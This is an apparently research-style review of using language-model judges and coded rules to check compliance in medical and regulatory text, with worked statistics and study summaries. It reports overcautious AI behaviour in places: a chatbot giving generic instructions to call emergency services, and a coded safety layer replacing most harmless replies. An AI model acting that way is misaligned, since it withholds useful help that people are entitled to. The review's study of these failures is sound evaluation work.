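There is some evidence for more lenient verdicts, because the two sets used different grades. For the 900 trials, the judge could only mark a rule as met or violated. For the 100 trials, both the annotators and the judge could also answer "Partial Yes". The baseline's rates for Procedures and Risks were about half of InformGen's on those 100 trials, far below the 73–90% the baseline had scored over the full set. The preprint doesn't explain the drop, but the extra grade could account for much of it if only a full "yes" counted as compliant.

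One of the risk rules shows how this might happen. Where relevant, a form should warn that private information could leak, explain how the researchers protect it, and describe the limits of that protection. A draft that gives the warning but not the limits meets only part of the rule. A judge that has to choose between "met" and "violated" may well choose "met", and the compliance rate then won't reflect the omission.

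InformGen's rate stayed high under both grading schemes, so its lead over the baseline looks real. The figure of nearly 100% is less certain, because it comes from two-grade verdicts and the annotators checked the judge's three-grade verdicts. To test the two-grade judge, one could run it on the same 100 trials and compare its verdicts with the human labels after merging "Partial Yes" with "no".

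### Written rules that still need judgement

The argument for replacing annotators applies to explicit rules, and not all 18 of InformGen's rules are explicit. The rule on duration is explicit because it requires the expected length of participation, including long-term follow-up where appropriate, and a reader can point to the sentence that states it.

Four of the nine risk rules, by contrast, open with a condition such as "if applicable" or "when appropriate". Under one of them, the form should warn that there may be risks nobody can yet foresee, but only if researchers have not completed long-term safety studies, such as animal tests for cancer. A judge that sees only the Risks section can't determine whether those studies were completed, so it may pass a draft that needed the warning or fail one that didn't.

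Another rule repeats the FDA's advice that a form need not list every possible risk, and it is unclear what would violate it. Annotators might disagree about whether a form with forty side effects is too long or properly thorough. A third rule is only a recommendation that sponsors consider whether the protocol and the consent form should cover birth control.

The test left out some rules that suit a judge better. The rule table in Wang and colleagues' preprint also covers confidentiality, alternative treatments and voluntary participation, but the comparison was limited to four sections. One omitted rule requires the form to state that the FDA may inspect the records, and another requires it to state that people may stop taking part at any time without penalty. These rules meet both conditions of the argument because their wording is clear and any evidence is in the form.

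People also agree more easily on explicit requirements. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an earlier comparison in which two trained reviewers checked published trials against the CONSORT list. They agreed completely on whether a report gave its inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria and main estimate. Their kappa was only 0.53 on whether the report adequately described allocation concealment, which keeps recruiters from knowing a participant's treatment group in advance, and 0.54 on departures from the protocol.

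Three language models that checked 20 trials for the same study also agreed with each other more on explicit items than on those that call for judgement. No person labelled those 20 trials, so the result doesn't show that the models were right on the explicit items. It does suggest that builders of a rule set could send people the items on which several models disagree.

The judge also needs the wording of the rule in its prompt. AusClinBench, a medical benchmark, includes a question about an advertising rule. Without the relevant clause, 12 of 28 models answered correctly, and with it all 28 did. This is a single question, and it tests answering rather than grading someone else's text. But a judge that relies on its training for the rule has the same disadvantage, and adding the clause takes only a few lines of prompt. Supplying the text is also the only dependable way to keep a judge up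 to date when a regulator revises its guidance.

### Judges of medical answers

Most of the newer evidence comes from judges that assess the quality of medical answers, not compliance with regulations. But these judges often work from written criteria, so they offer some evidence of how well a model applies an explicit standard. A 2026 scoping analysis of 13 studies found agreement ranging from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

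Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) report one of the more detailed tests in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*. They studied a chatbot at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients sent it 1,285 messages. Two physicians labelled each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

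The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that powered the chatbot. Its prompt turned the physicians' criteria into a sequence of decisions. The judge first classified the patient's message as within or outside the chatbot's scope. It then checked in-scope answers against approved clinical guidance and, for out-of-scope messages, checked whether the chatbot had declined or redirected the patient. The prompt also contained worked examples and rules for borderline cases. The researchers refined it using 132 practice questions written by two physicians and made no further changes before the test on real patients.

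The judge and the physicians chose the same one of four categories in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Collaco and colleagues also merged the categories into correct and incorrect responses:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians: incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |
| Total | 913 | 372 | 1,285 |

The judge caught 322 of the 357 faulty responses, or 90.2%, with a confidence interval from 87% to 93%. About 87% of its flags were correct. This is stronger evidence than InformGen's near-perfect sections provide, because more than a quarter of the responses were faulty, which gave the judge many chances to miss one. The interval is probably a little too narrow, since many of the messages came from the same patients.

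Here the judge was stricter than the physicians. The researchers read all 50 responses that the physicians had accepted and the judge had flagged. The judge had flagged half of them for being incomplete or not specific enough, for example about the timing of a step in recovery, and another ten for a generic or overcautious instruction to call emergency services. A hospital could reasonably prefer some of the judge's verdicts to the physicians'.

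The chatbot was supposed to decline questions on certain subjects, including insurance and costs, a rule that resembles regulatory restrictions such as the ban on promoting off-label uses. The physicians found 33 messages it had answered when it should have declined, and the judge caught 28 of them (85%). With so few cases, the interval runs from 73% to 97%. In the five it missed, the judge misapplied the boundary even though the prompt defined it, treating the message as within the chatbot's scope and the answer as good.

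Although the figures are good, Collaco and colleagues recommend using the judge to aid physicians, not replace them. They point out that they did not design the study to establish that the two are equivalent. An equivalence study would have to set in advance how much worse than a physician the judge can be and still count as equivalent.

In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) split the judge's task into smaller decisions. Their benchmark, PhysAssistBench, tests whether a model can help a doctor by looking up patient records, questioning a simulated patient and drawing conclusions. Each answer has its own list of short criteria, such as whether it reports a laboratory value correctly. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, received the answer, the facts from the patient's record and the criteria, and passed or failed the answer on each criterion.

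Trained annotators labelled 3,864 of these items in English and Chinese. The paper distinguishes these annotators from the physician who helped to validate the cases. The judge agreed with the annotators on 95.37% of the items, and on more than 91% in every reported subset by task, language or type of criterion. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5.

Raw agreement can hide missed failures, but the effect here is limited. GLM-5 met about 70% of the criteria across the whole benchmark. If the labelled sample has a similar pass rate, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the annotators on only about 70% of items. Under the same assumption, the judge tested here would have caught about 86% of the failures even if all its errors were missed failures. If its errors were evenly split between missed failures and false alarms, kappa would be about 0.89.

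This is probably the best support for the view among the medical studies, because the criteria are short and specific and the judge has the facts it needs to apply them. InformGen's judge, by contrast, had to assess risks without seeing the protocol. The result suggests that a compliance judge would do better with narrower rules and the relevant part of the protocol in its prompt, but a test of clinical assistance can't establish the judge's recall on FDA rules.

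### A comparison with FDA assessors

Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) built *FDARxBench* with FDA staff on the research team. The benchmark contains 17,223 questions about 700 US drug labels, the official documents that describe how to use a medicine. A model has to answer from the label, cite the passage, and decline if the label has no answer. The questions test how well a model reads regulatory documents, not whether a text complies with a rule.

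A judge compared each answer with a reference answer. To validate it, Xiong and colleagues had three annotators with backgrounds in computer science and biomedical data science grade a small sample. The judge agreed with their consensus on 15 of 19 answers (79%) that drew on one section of a label and on 11 of 15 (73%) that drew on two. The annotators agreed with one another on 80–85% of the one-section answers and 50–88% of the two-section answers, so the judge's agreement was just below the human range for the first group and within it for the second.

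If "positive" means a correct answer, the published precision and recall imply that the judge rejected 14 of the 15 answers the annotators considered wrong and seven of the 19 they considered right. For a compliance check, rejecting right answers would be a safer error than accepting wrong ones, but 34 answers are too few to support much of a conclusion.

In another part of the validation, three FDA assessors, who review applications for generic drugs, rated 50 questions on whether they were relevant enough to keep. They received the same written instructions as the GPT model that did the filtering. When "maybe" was counted as a yes, the assessors agreed with one another on 88% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.72.

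The model agreed with the assessors' majority on 76% of the questions, with an F1 of 0.85. The assessors would have kept 35 questions and rejected 15. The model kept 34 of the 35 but rejected only four of the 15. Its agreement was only six percentage points higher than keeping every question would have given, and the kappa calculated from these counts is only about 0.29.

This test arguably falls outside the claim about explicit rules, because relevance to a drug reviewer is a matter of judgement. But the instructions were in writing, and the assessors applied them consistently enough for a kappa of 0.72. They presumably drew on years of reviewing applications to decide what the words meant in practice. A rule set may also contain rules that depend on this kind of experience, and its writers may not notice because the wording seems explicit to them.

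## The case for using the judge only to sort text for human review

A judge that is too unreliable to make the final decision can still help people choose what to read. On this view, a passage the judge marks "violated" goes to a human reviewer, who decides whether it breaks the rule. A mark of "met" means only that the passage has lower priority for review.

In the 1,000-check example, the judge flagged 49 checks, of which 30 were real violations. A reviewer who read only those 49 would find 60% of the violations by reading 5% of the checks. A random sample of 49 checks would contain two or three violations on average.

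A judge could save reviewers a lot of time. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, describe a study in which a judge scored a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. They still conclude that judges should support human reviewers, not replace them. Their review shares several authors with the Mayo Clinic study, so the two don't support this view independently.

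A person must also be accountable for the decision. Collaco and colleagues cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it. Whether the article covers a compliance judge depends on the judge's intended use.

### How much to flag

A false alarm costs a reviewer a few minutes, while a missed violation can leave a trial participant unaware of a serious risk. If the judge could give the probability that a check is a violation, the cheapest policy would be to flag every check above this threshold:

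threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs as much as 99 false alarms, it is 1%.

Most judges return a verdict without a probability, but researchers can make them more or less cautious, for example by flagging every "partly met". Suppose a more cautious prompt makes the judge in the example flag 200 checks, consisting of 45 of the 50 violations and 155 false alarms. The table compares the weighted total of errors under three policies, counting each false alarm as one unit and assuming that reviewers recognise every violation they read.

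| Cost of one miss | Read the 49 flags | Read the 200 flags | Read all 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 119 | 180 | 950 |
| 50 false alarms | 1,019 | 405 | 950 |
| 500 false alarms | 10,019 | 2,655 | 950 |

The cautious prompt becomes the better choice once a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Above about 159 times, people should read everything. The ratio also differs between rules, since omitting liver damage from a form does more harm than omitting the length of the trial. A hospital could reasonably have people read every Risks section and rely on the judge's flags for the Duration section.

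The Mayo Clinic results allow the same calculation with real data. Physicians who read only the 372 responses the judge flagged would have read 29% of the total and found 322 of the 357 faulty ones. That is better than reading everything unless missing a fault is worse than about 25 unnecessary readings. Missing wrong advice about medication before surgery might well be worse than that. Collaco and colleagues suggest sending uncertain or safety-sensitive responses to physicians and leaving the rest to automated screening, but they present this as a proposal for future studies.

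### Sampling what the judge passed

If people read only the text the judge flags, they won't discover the violations it missed. Reviewers usually address this by also reading a random sample of the passed text. In the example, 20 violations remain among the 951 passed checks, so a sample of 100 would contain about two of them on average, with an 11% chance of containing none.

Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch the remaining violations, but it can be used to estimate how many there are. Two violations in 100 checks suggest about 19 among all 951, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 67. Even if the sample contained no violations, the judge could still have missed about two dozen.

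If people instead label a random sample of the whole batch, including both flagged and passed checks, they can use it to correct the judge's compliance rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method, which combines many cheap machine predictions with a few trusted labels. For a compliance rate, the estimator is

corrected rate = judge's rate on the batch − (judge's rate on the sample − annotators' rate on the sample)

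This is the simple correction that failed earlier, when the labelled sample came from a different generator. If the sample is drawn at random from the batch itself, the correction is right on average, however poor the judge is.

For example, the weak generator's true compliance rate is 70%, but the judge's estimate is 80.6%. If the judge checks 10,000 items and annotators label another 200 chosen at random from the same text, the annotators would typically consider 140 of the 200 compliant (70%) and the judge would pass 161 (80.5%). Subtracting the judge's overestimate on those 200 items gives a corrected rate of 80.6 − (80.5 − 70.0), or 70.1%.

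The margin of error depends mainly on how often the judge and the annotators disagree:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (verdict − label) ÷ sample size + variance of verdicts ÷ batch size)

Here, "met" counts as 1 and "violated" as 0. The table compares the margins that different methods get from the same 200 labels.

| Method | 95% margin either side |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.4 points |
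| Rogan-Gladen correction | 7.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | 4.7 points |

Without the judge, annotators would need about 330 labels to match the 4.9-point margin. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than the human labels alone because it divides by Youden's J, which is only 0.58 for this judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

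The plain version can also be less precise than human labels alone. For the generator with a true rate of 99%, its margin of error would be about 50% wider, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the data. For this generator the best weight is about 0.22, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

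With very few labels, even the tuned version may not help. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software tool that requires at least 15 labelled items before it reports such statistics. That seems far too few for compliance checks, because if 5% of items contain violations, a sample of 15 would include less than one violation on average.

Each generator also needs its own labelled sample. The extra labelling may be worthwhile, because in Fiedler's simulations PPI++ stayed reliable when the judge was more accurate on one generator's text than on another's, whereas a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same recalls for both generators sometimes did worse than no correction.

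### An audit of German insurance websites

Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, applied sorting to a much larger body of text. Germany's statutory health insurers publish advice on illness, treatment and benefits, and they have too many pages for specialists to recheck continuously. The audit narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Done by | Result |
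|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web crawler | 56,198 pages from 84 websites or sub-sites |
| Triage | Fixed rules and a cheaper language model | 18,215 pages sent for in-depth review, 37,983 given lower priority |
| In-depth review | Language model, with relevant law added to some prompts | 35,998 records of passages that may need attention |
| Evidence check | Code | Quotation found in the page's text for 31,347 records |
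| Queue for people | Routing labels | 21,452 records |

About a third of the records concerned transparency, a quarter legal framing and 17% medical content. The most widespread pattern, with 1,874 records on 67 websites, was text that might fall under Germany's law on health advertising. Möller treats these records as reasons to check whether the law applies and whether the evidence supports the text, not as violations.

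Before anyone publishes a finding about a page or an insurer, a person has to check the quotation, its context, the official source and the counterarguments. The paper reports no findings that a person has confirmed. The only follow-up was a review of eight cases by another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which kept five, rated two borderline and rejected one.

Möller also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check 300 of the pages that triage had set aside, chosen mostly from types more likely to contain problems. It flagged 100 as possibly needing review, but only one of the 30 pages with few warning signs. The results depended heavily on the model. Of the same 100 pages, Kimi K2.6 marked 31 as serious candidates for review and DeepSeek v4 Pro marked seven.

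Möller cautions against using the counts to estimate the share of pages with errors, conclude that an insurer broke the law, or rank insurers. A lower-priority page may still contain errors, and two models that agree may both be making the same mistake.

The audit therefore shows that sorting is feasible on this scale, but not that the queue contains most of the real problems. Reviewing the 21,452 records at ten minutes each would still take one person about two years. Möller is also developing a commercial audit service for such websites and hasn't released the prompts or the production code. A random sample of pages labelled by specialists would be the most useful addition.

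### Verifying every item with MedCheckLLM

People can also verify everything the judge produces, although this saves less time. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* (Schubert, Soyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, designed to compare medical reports with clinical guidelines.

The language model identifies the diagnosis in a report and suggests a guideline. A medical expert chooses the guideline, and ordinary software retrieves its text. The model turns the guideline into a checklist if it isn't one already, then decides whether the report meets each item. A physician verifies the result.

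On 17 simulated headache reports, GPT-4 assessed 67 of 77 checklist items correctly (87%). On reports that physicians had written about four other neurological conditions, it assessed 24 of 31 correctly (77%, confidence interval 60% to 89%). Its scores on these conditions ranged from 7 of 7 for stroke to 6 of 10 for bleeding around the brain, which also had the least detailed checklist.

GPT-4 suggested a real guideline for only 12 of the 17 headache reports, so an expert was clearly needed to choose the guideline. GPT-4 and Claude-3, the other model tested, are now old, and newer models would probably do better. More importantly, Schubert and colleagues don't report how many of the model's errors the physician corrected or how much time the system saved. Those results would show whether the physician's final check works.

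### Matching the evidence to the risk

The evidence required before using a judge should depend on the consequences of its errors. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) turn this principle into a set of requirements in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 13 used no human validators and the other 36 used a median of three. Only one of the 49 had put a judge into production.

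Their framework, MedJUDGE, groups its requirements under validity, safety and accountability. The requirements become stricter over three risk tiers, as this selection shows:

| | Tier A | Tier B | Tier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Research and education | Support work that people verify before clinical use | Output that may directly influence care |
| Judge's model family | Preferably not the generator's | Test with a different family | Test with a panel of several families |
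| Expert validation | Panel at one site | Specialists at several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Monitoring | Fixed model version, dates logged | Recalibration every quarter | Continuous |
| Maximum error of the whole system | 30% | 10% | 5% |

At every tier, a judge must also pass three bias tests. Its scores should hardly change when the order of the answers or the scoring scale changes, and they should be almost unrelated to text length.

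The limit on error applies to the whole system because mistakes can accumulate across judges. If three judges work in sequence and each is wrong 15% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. A majority vote of the three would be wrong only 6.1% of the time if their errors were independent. Li, Akhtar and colleagues estimate 11.4% for judges from the same model family, which tend to make the same mistakes.

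Consent-form checks probably belong in Tier B, which includes quality checks on clinical documents. The judge in the 1,000-check example would easily meet that tier's error limit because it is wrong on 3.9% of checks, but it misses 40% of the violations. Li, Akhtar and colleagues call their limits preliminary, and for compliance checks it would be more useful to require that a judge catch a minimum share of violations.

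### Whether reviewers defer to the judge

Sorting works only if reviewers judge the text independently. The evidence on whether they do is worrying, although most of it comes from clinicians who received diagnostic advice rather than from people checking a compliance judge.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy on questions from 71% to 83%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% without one. A judge that quotes the rule and gives a reason could have the same effect on human reviewers.

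Experience only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

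Clinicians can also be too sceptical. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 27% of one reasoning model's incorrect outputs but distrusted 53% of its correct ones. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, found no sign in the physicians' notes that they had copied its assessments. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but less reassuring about whether the chatbot swayed individual decisions.

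According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also seem to defer more as the output gets harder to check. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what isn't there. A consent form that leaves out a risk has this kind of error.

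When a reviewer defers to a false alarm from the judge, the result is usually an unnecessary edit. Deferring to a wrong "met" is worse, because the violation stays in the text and goes uncounted in the sample used to estimate the judge's misses. If two in every 100 passed checks are missed violations, and reviewers who see the verdict overlook half of them, a sample of 100 will turn up about one, and the estimated number of misses will be half what it should be.

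A simple precaution is to mix the sampled texts with the flagged ones and have reviewers record their own labels before they see the judge's verdicts. Reviews take longer this way because reviewers can't start from the judge's reasons. Managers can also add texts with known violations to find out how many the reviewers catch.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues suggest tracking how often people override the judge and holding a formal review if the rate exceeds a threshold such as 15%. That trigger doesn't suit a judge used for sorting. In the example, a careful reviewer would overturn 19 of the 49 flags (39%). With the cautious prompt, the reviewer would overturn 155 of the 200 flags (78%), even when that prompt is the cheaper choice. An override rate near zero would be more worrying here, because it would suggest reviewers had stopped checking.

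## The case for computing the verdict with coded rules

A reviewer who thinks a judge's verdict is wrong can overrule it but can't easily find out what caused the error, because the model processed the text and the rule together and its stated reason may not describe how it reached the verdict. Supporters of coded rules would have a language model report facts about the text, for example that a reply names a drug and gives a dose, and have ordinary program code apply the rule to those facts.

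When coded rules compute the verdict, a person can read how each verdict was derived. If a verdict is wrong, the error lies in an extracted fact or in the rule, and the reviewer can see which one to correct. The same facts always give the same verdict. When a regulator revises its guidance, a programmer can change the rule and recompute old verdicts from the stored facts, unless the new rule needs facts that were never extracted.

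A judge's verdict may not depend on the rule in its prompt. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, deleted the rule from the prompts of five open models across 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, and the verdict changed in only 5.3% of cases. Easy cases explain much of this, since a model can often recognise a flagrant violation without reading the rule. When a model did need the rule to reach the right verdict, it followed the rule closely. But a judge's accuracy alone doesn't show that it applied the rule in its prompt, whereas code can't produce a verdict without a rule.

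### From clinical judgement to code

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a coded check for chatbot replies in conversations about mental health. They drafted four rules from published guidelines. Two clinicians on the research team, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, then corrected and finalised the rules. The clinicians independently labelled 94 user messages by type, severity and relevant rules, and answered questions about how the rules should work.

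Their disagreements exposed gaps in the draft. In a pilot of 19 messages, kappa was only 0.51 on whether the crisis rule was relevant, partly because the draft didn't say whether "harm to self" included self-injury without suicidal intent. The more experienced of the two clinicians decided that it did but that it didn't include disordered eating, and the team wrote both decisions into the code. The rules depend heavily on this clinician, who settled all four open questions about them and whose labels became the reference for 52 messages on which the two had disagreed.

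| Rule | A reply violates it if | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The message is at crisis level or about self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers | Replaces the reply |
| Referral | Severity is at least moderate, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | Adds a line suggesting one |
| Medication | The reply names a medication and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Replaces the reply |
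| Non-reinforcement | The conversation is about self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | Replaces the reply |

To apply these rules, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B reads the message and the reply and answers 16 questions. Seven concern the message, such as whether it mentions lethal means, and nine concern the reply, such as whether it names a medication. A text search for 988 and 911 replaces the model's answer on whether the reply contains a recognised number. The code then computes the severity and applies each rule. For the crisis rule it works like this:

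```
severity = crisis, if the message contains any crisis signal;
           otherwise the higher of the distress and impairment grades

violated = (severity is crisis OR the context is self-harm)
           AND the reply contains neither 988 nor 911
```

Suppose a user mentions self-injury, and the reply recommends a therapist but gives no crisis number. The code replaces the reply and reports that the crisis rule applied because the context was self-harm and the number was missing. If the extractor can't determine a fact, the code uses the more cautious value, so an unclear crisis signal counts as a crisis.

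The team also used a logic solver to prove seven properties of the rules, for example that disordered eating below crisis level never triggers the crisis rule. A separate program ran all 393,216 valid combinations of facts through the rules and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome. These checks guard against contradictions when someone edits a rule, but they can't show that the extracted facts are true.

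### The coded layer compared with a judge

Lyu and colleagues compared this coded layer with a judge on 294 conversations. They took 94 from the messages the clinicians labelled and 50 from each of four groups: harmless messages, open crises, indirect requests for information, and messages likely to test the medication and non-reinforcement rules. Five chatbots wrote the replies. The judge was the same Llama model, given the full text of the rules but not the result of the text search.

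The two methods reached the same final outcome in only 104 conversations (35.4%). They agreed on the medication rule in 95.2% of conversations and on the referral rule in 42.2%.

| | Coded layer | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number although the reply contained one | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms on the crisis rule | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed violations of the crisis rule | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
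| Replaced replies to harmless messages | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Time per item | 13.99 seconds | 4.04 seconds |

The judge was plainly wrong when it required replies to add a number they already contained. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54 of them. So it could find the number but didn't use that fact correctly when it judged the rule. A text search takes very little compute, and giving its result to the judge might have prevented many of these errors. But most of the disagreements would have remained. Even after the researchers cancelled these requirements and combined the judge's answers in the same way as the coded layer's, the final outcomes matched in only 41.5% of conversations.

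A small change to the prompt improved the judge's results much more on another rule. At first the judge had to answer without giving reasons, and it flagged 106 replies for reinforcing harmful behaviour. The first author checked 20 of these flags, consulting a clinician on ambiguous cases, and found that 19 of the replies contained neither a numeric target nor an affirmation. When the judge could write out its reasons, its flags fell to 35, and its agreement with the coded layer on this rule rose from 63.9% to 88.1%. But agreement on the final outcome reached only 41.2%, and the judge still wrongly marked 54 replies as lacking a crisis number.

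Going by the clinicians' labels, the judge was better at avoiding false alarms. Those labels covered the users' messages but not the replies, so for most of the disagreements nobody knows which method was right.

In the confirmatory test, the coded layer's caution led to many more replaced replies. Lyu and colleagues scored the same replies to 500 borderline health prompts, drawn from a benchmark that measures unnecessary refusals, before and after revising the rules and the extraction prompt. The share of replies replaced rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. The rule changes accounted for a net six of the 50 additional replacements, and the reworded extraction prompt for the rest. In 56 conversations the extractor marked acute distress as undetermined, which the code treated as a crisis.

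After the revision, only 11% of replies passed unchanged, while 73% received an added line suggesting professional help. If the code had treated undetermined facts as absent, 471 of the 500 replies would have passed. The clinicians saw how few replies passed unchanged under the cautious setting and chose to keep it. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the layer isn't ready for users.

Because the researchers had stored the facts, they could trace the added replacements to the new prompt and test other settings without rerunning the model. This is good evidence that coded verdicts are easier to diagnose, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate.

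### Verdicts on repeated runs

Code gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same facts, but a language model may extract different facts on another run. The variation depends partly on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. With randomness switched off, Lyu and colleagues' judge gave the same outcome in all three runs for each of the 294 conversations. At a temperature of 0.7, the final outcome changed between runs in 10.2% of conversations for the judge and 12.6% for the coded layer.

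The coded layer was therefore no more repeatable than the judge from start to finish. Still, the outcome stayed the same in 71.5% of the conversations where at least one extracted fact changed. For instance, a reply that contains 988 meets the crisis rule however the extractor grades the user's distress. The researchers could also trace each of the 37 changed outcomes to particular facts, which they couldn't do for the judge's 30.

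Switching off randomness doesn't always make a judge's scores repeatable. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero and had four models score, five times, 122 patient summaries written by medical students. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels, was at least 0.99 between runs for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 0.32 to 0.52 for the small Mistral 7B.

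The rate also depends on the task. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to general questions 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of their choices differed from their majority choice. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Those figures probably overstate the inconsistency to expect with explicit compliance rules, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers.

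A judge can also reach the same verdict on every run but give different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had judges check the output of two simulated personnel tools against written instructions. Their verdicts agreed across runs more than 99% of the time, but for rules that required counting, their stated reasons agreed as little as 19% of the time. For example, a judge might give a different word count on each run but always conclude that the text was within the limit. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything that it can check exactly.

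Repeatability is a weak sign of accuracy. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which tested models on answers about global health, found a mean kappa of 0.90 between repeated runs of the same judge but only 0.22 between the judges and human evaluators.

### Checks that need no extraction

Code can check some rules directly, without a language model. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such a check with a language model judge in *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 300 short descriptions of healthcare companies' shares from supplied data. The descriptions were not clinical, but they had to follow a written rulebook.

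Code checked six rules, including one that every number must match the data. All 6,252 numbers did. The only violations concerned a ban on naming categories of data that weren't in the input, and they all involved the word "regulatory" in one stock phrase about unavailable data. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged 299 of the texts, with the same data and a prompt that listed invented categories as a violation:

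| | Judge: passed | Judge: flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: compliant | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| Code: violated | 65 | 14 | 79 |
| Total | 285 | 14 | 299 |

The language model's agreement with human annotators was 0.78, but passing every text would have given 0.74. Kappa was 0.24, and the model caught only 18% of the violations.

The 79 violations are one error repeated, so they are little evidence of how well GPT-5 would find other kinds. No person reviewed the texts, and the word was arguably harmless, but the judge should have treated it the same way every time and did not. The coded checks also had a gap, because their list of forecasting words omitted five terms that the rulebook banned, including "could" and "may". The researchers had to run another search to confirm that none appeared.

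### Coding two consent-form rules

The requirement that a consent form state the expected duration of participation reduces easily to a fact and a test. For the made-up cancer trial, the extractor might return:

```
amount: 18
unit: months
quotation: "You will be in this study for about 18 months."
```

The code returns "met" if there is an amount and a unit of time, and if the quotation appears in the form. Checking the quotation catches a duration the extractor has invented. With the same facts from the protocol, code could also check whether 18 months is correct.

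Even this rule requires some decisions. If participants take tablets for six months and then receive a yearly phone call for five years, the form should probably give both periods. Wang and colleagues traced most of InformGen's factual errors about duration to ambiguity over how long active participation lasts. They also found that GPT-4o-mini had trouble calculating durations. A coded system could extract "six 28-day cycles" and do the multiplication in code.

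The rule on reasonably foreseeable risks can be just as short in code:

```
required = risks in the protocol that are likely or serious
missing  = required risks that the form does not describe
verdict  = "violated" if anything is missing, otherwise "met"
```

Nearly all the difficulty here is in the extraction. The model has to decide which risks are serious and whether a sentence in the form describes one of them. "Some people had changes in their liver tests" mentions the liver, but a participant may not realise from it that the drug can cause serious damage. A team could define "likely" as affecting at least one participant in ten, which would make the results more consistent, but that number isn't in the regulation.

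When the rule is coded, a reviewer who sees "missing: liver damage" knows what to look for in the form and can dispute that single finding. The verdict still depends on how accurately the model reads the protocol and the form.

### Extraction errors, cost and meaning

The strongest reason to doubt this approach is that the code doesn't check the facts it is given. If a rule uses five facts, each correct 95% of the time with independent errors, all five will be correct only 77% of the time. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, repeated runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 classifications of clinical cues, so even simple extraction varies between runs. Missing information can also lead to errors. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* found that models tended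 to infer that a patient qualified when the correct answer was "undeterminable".

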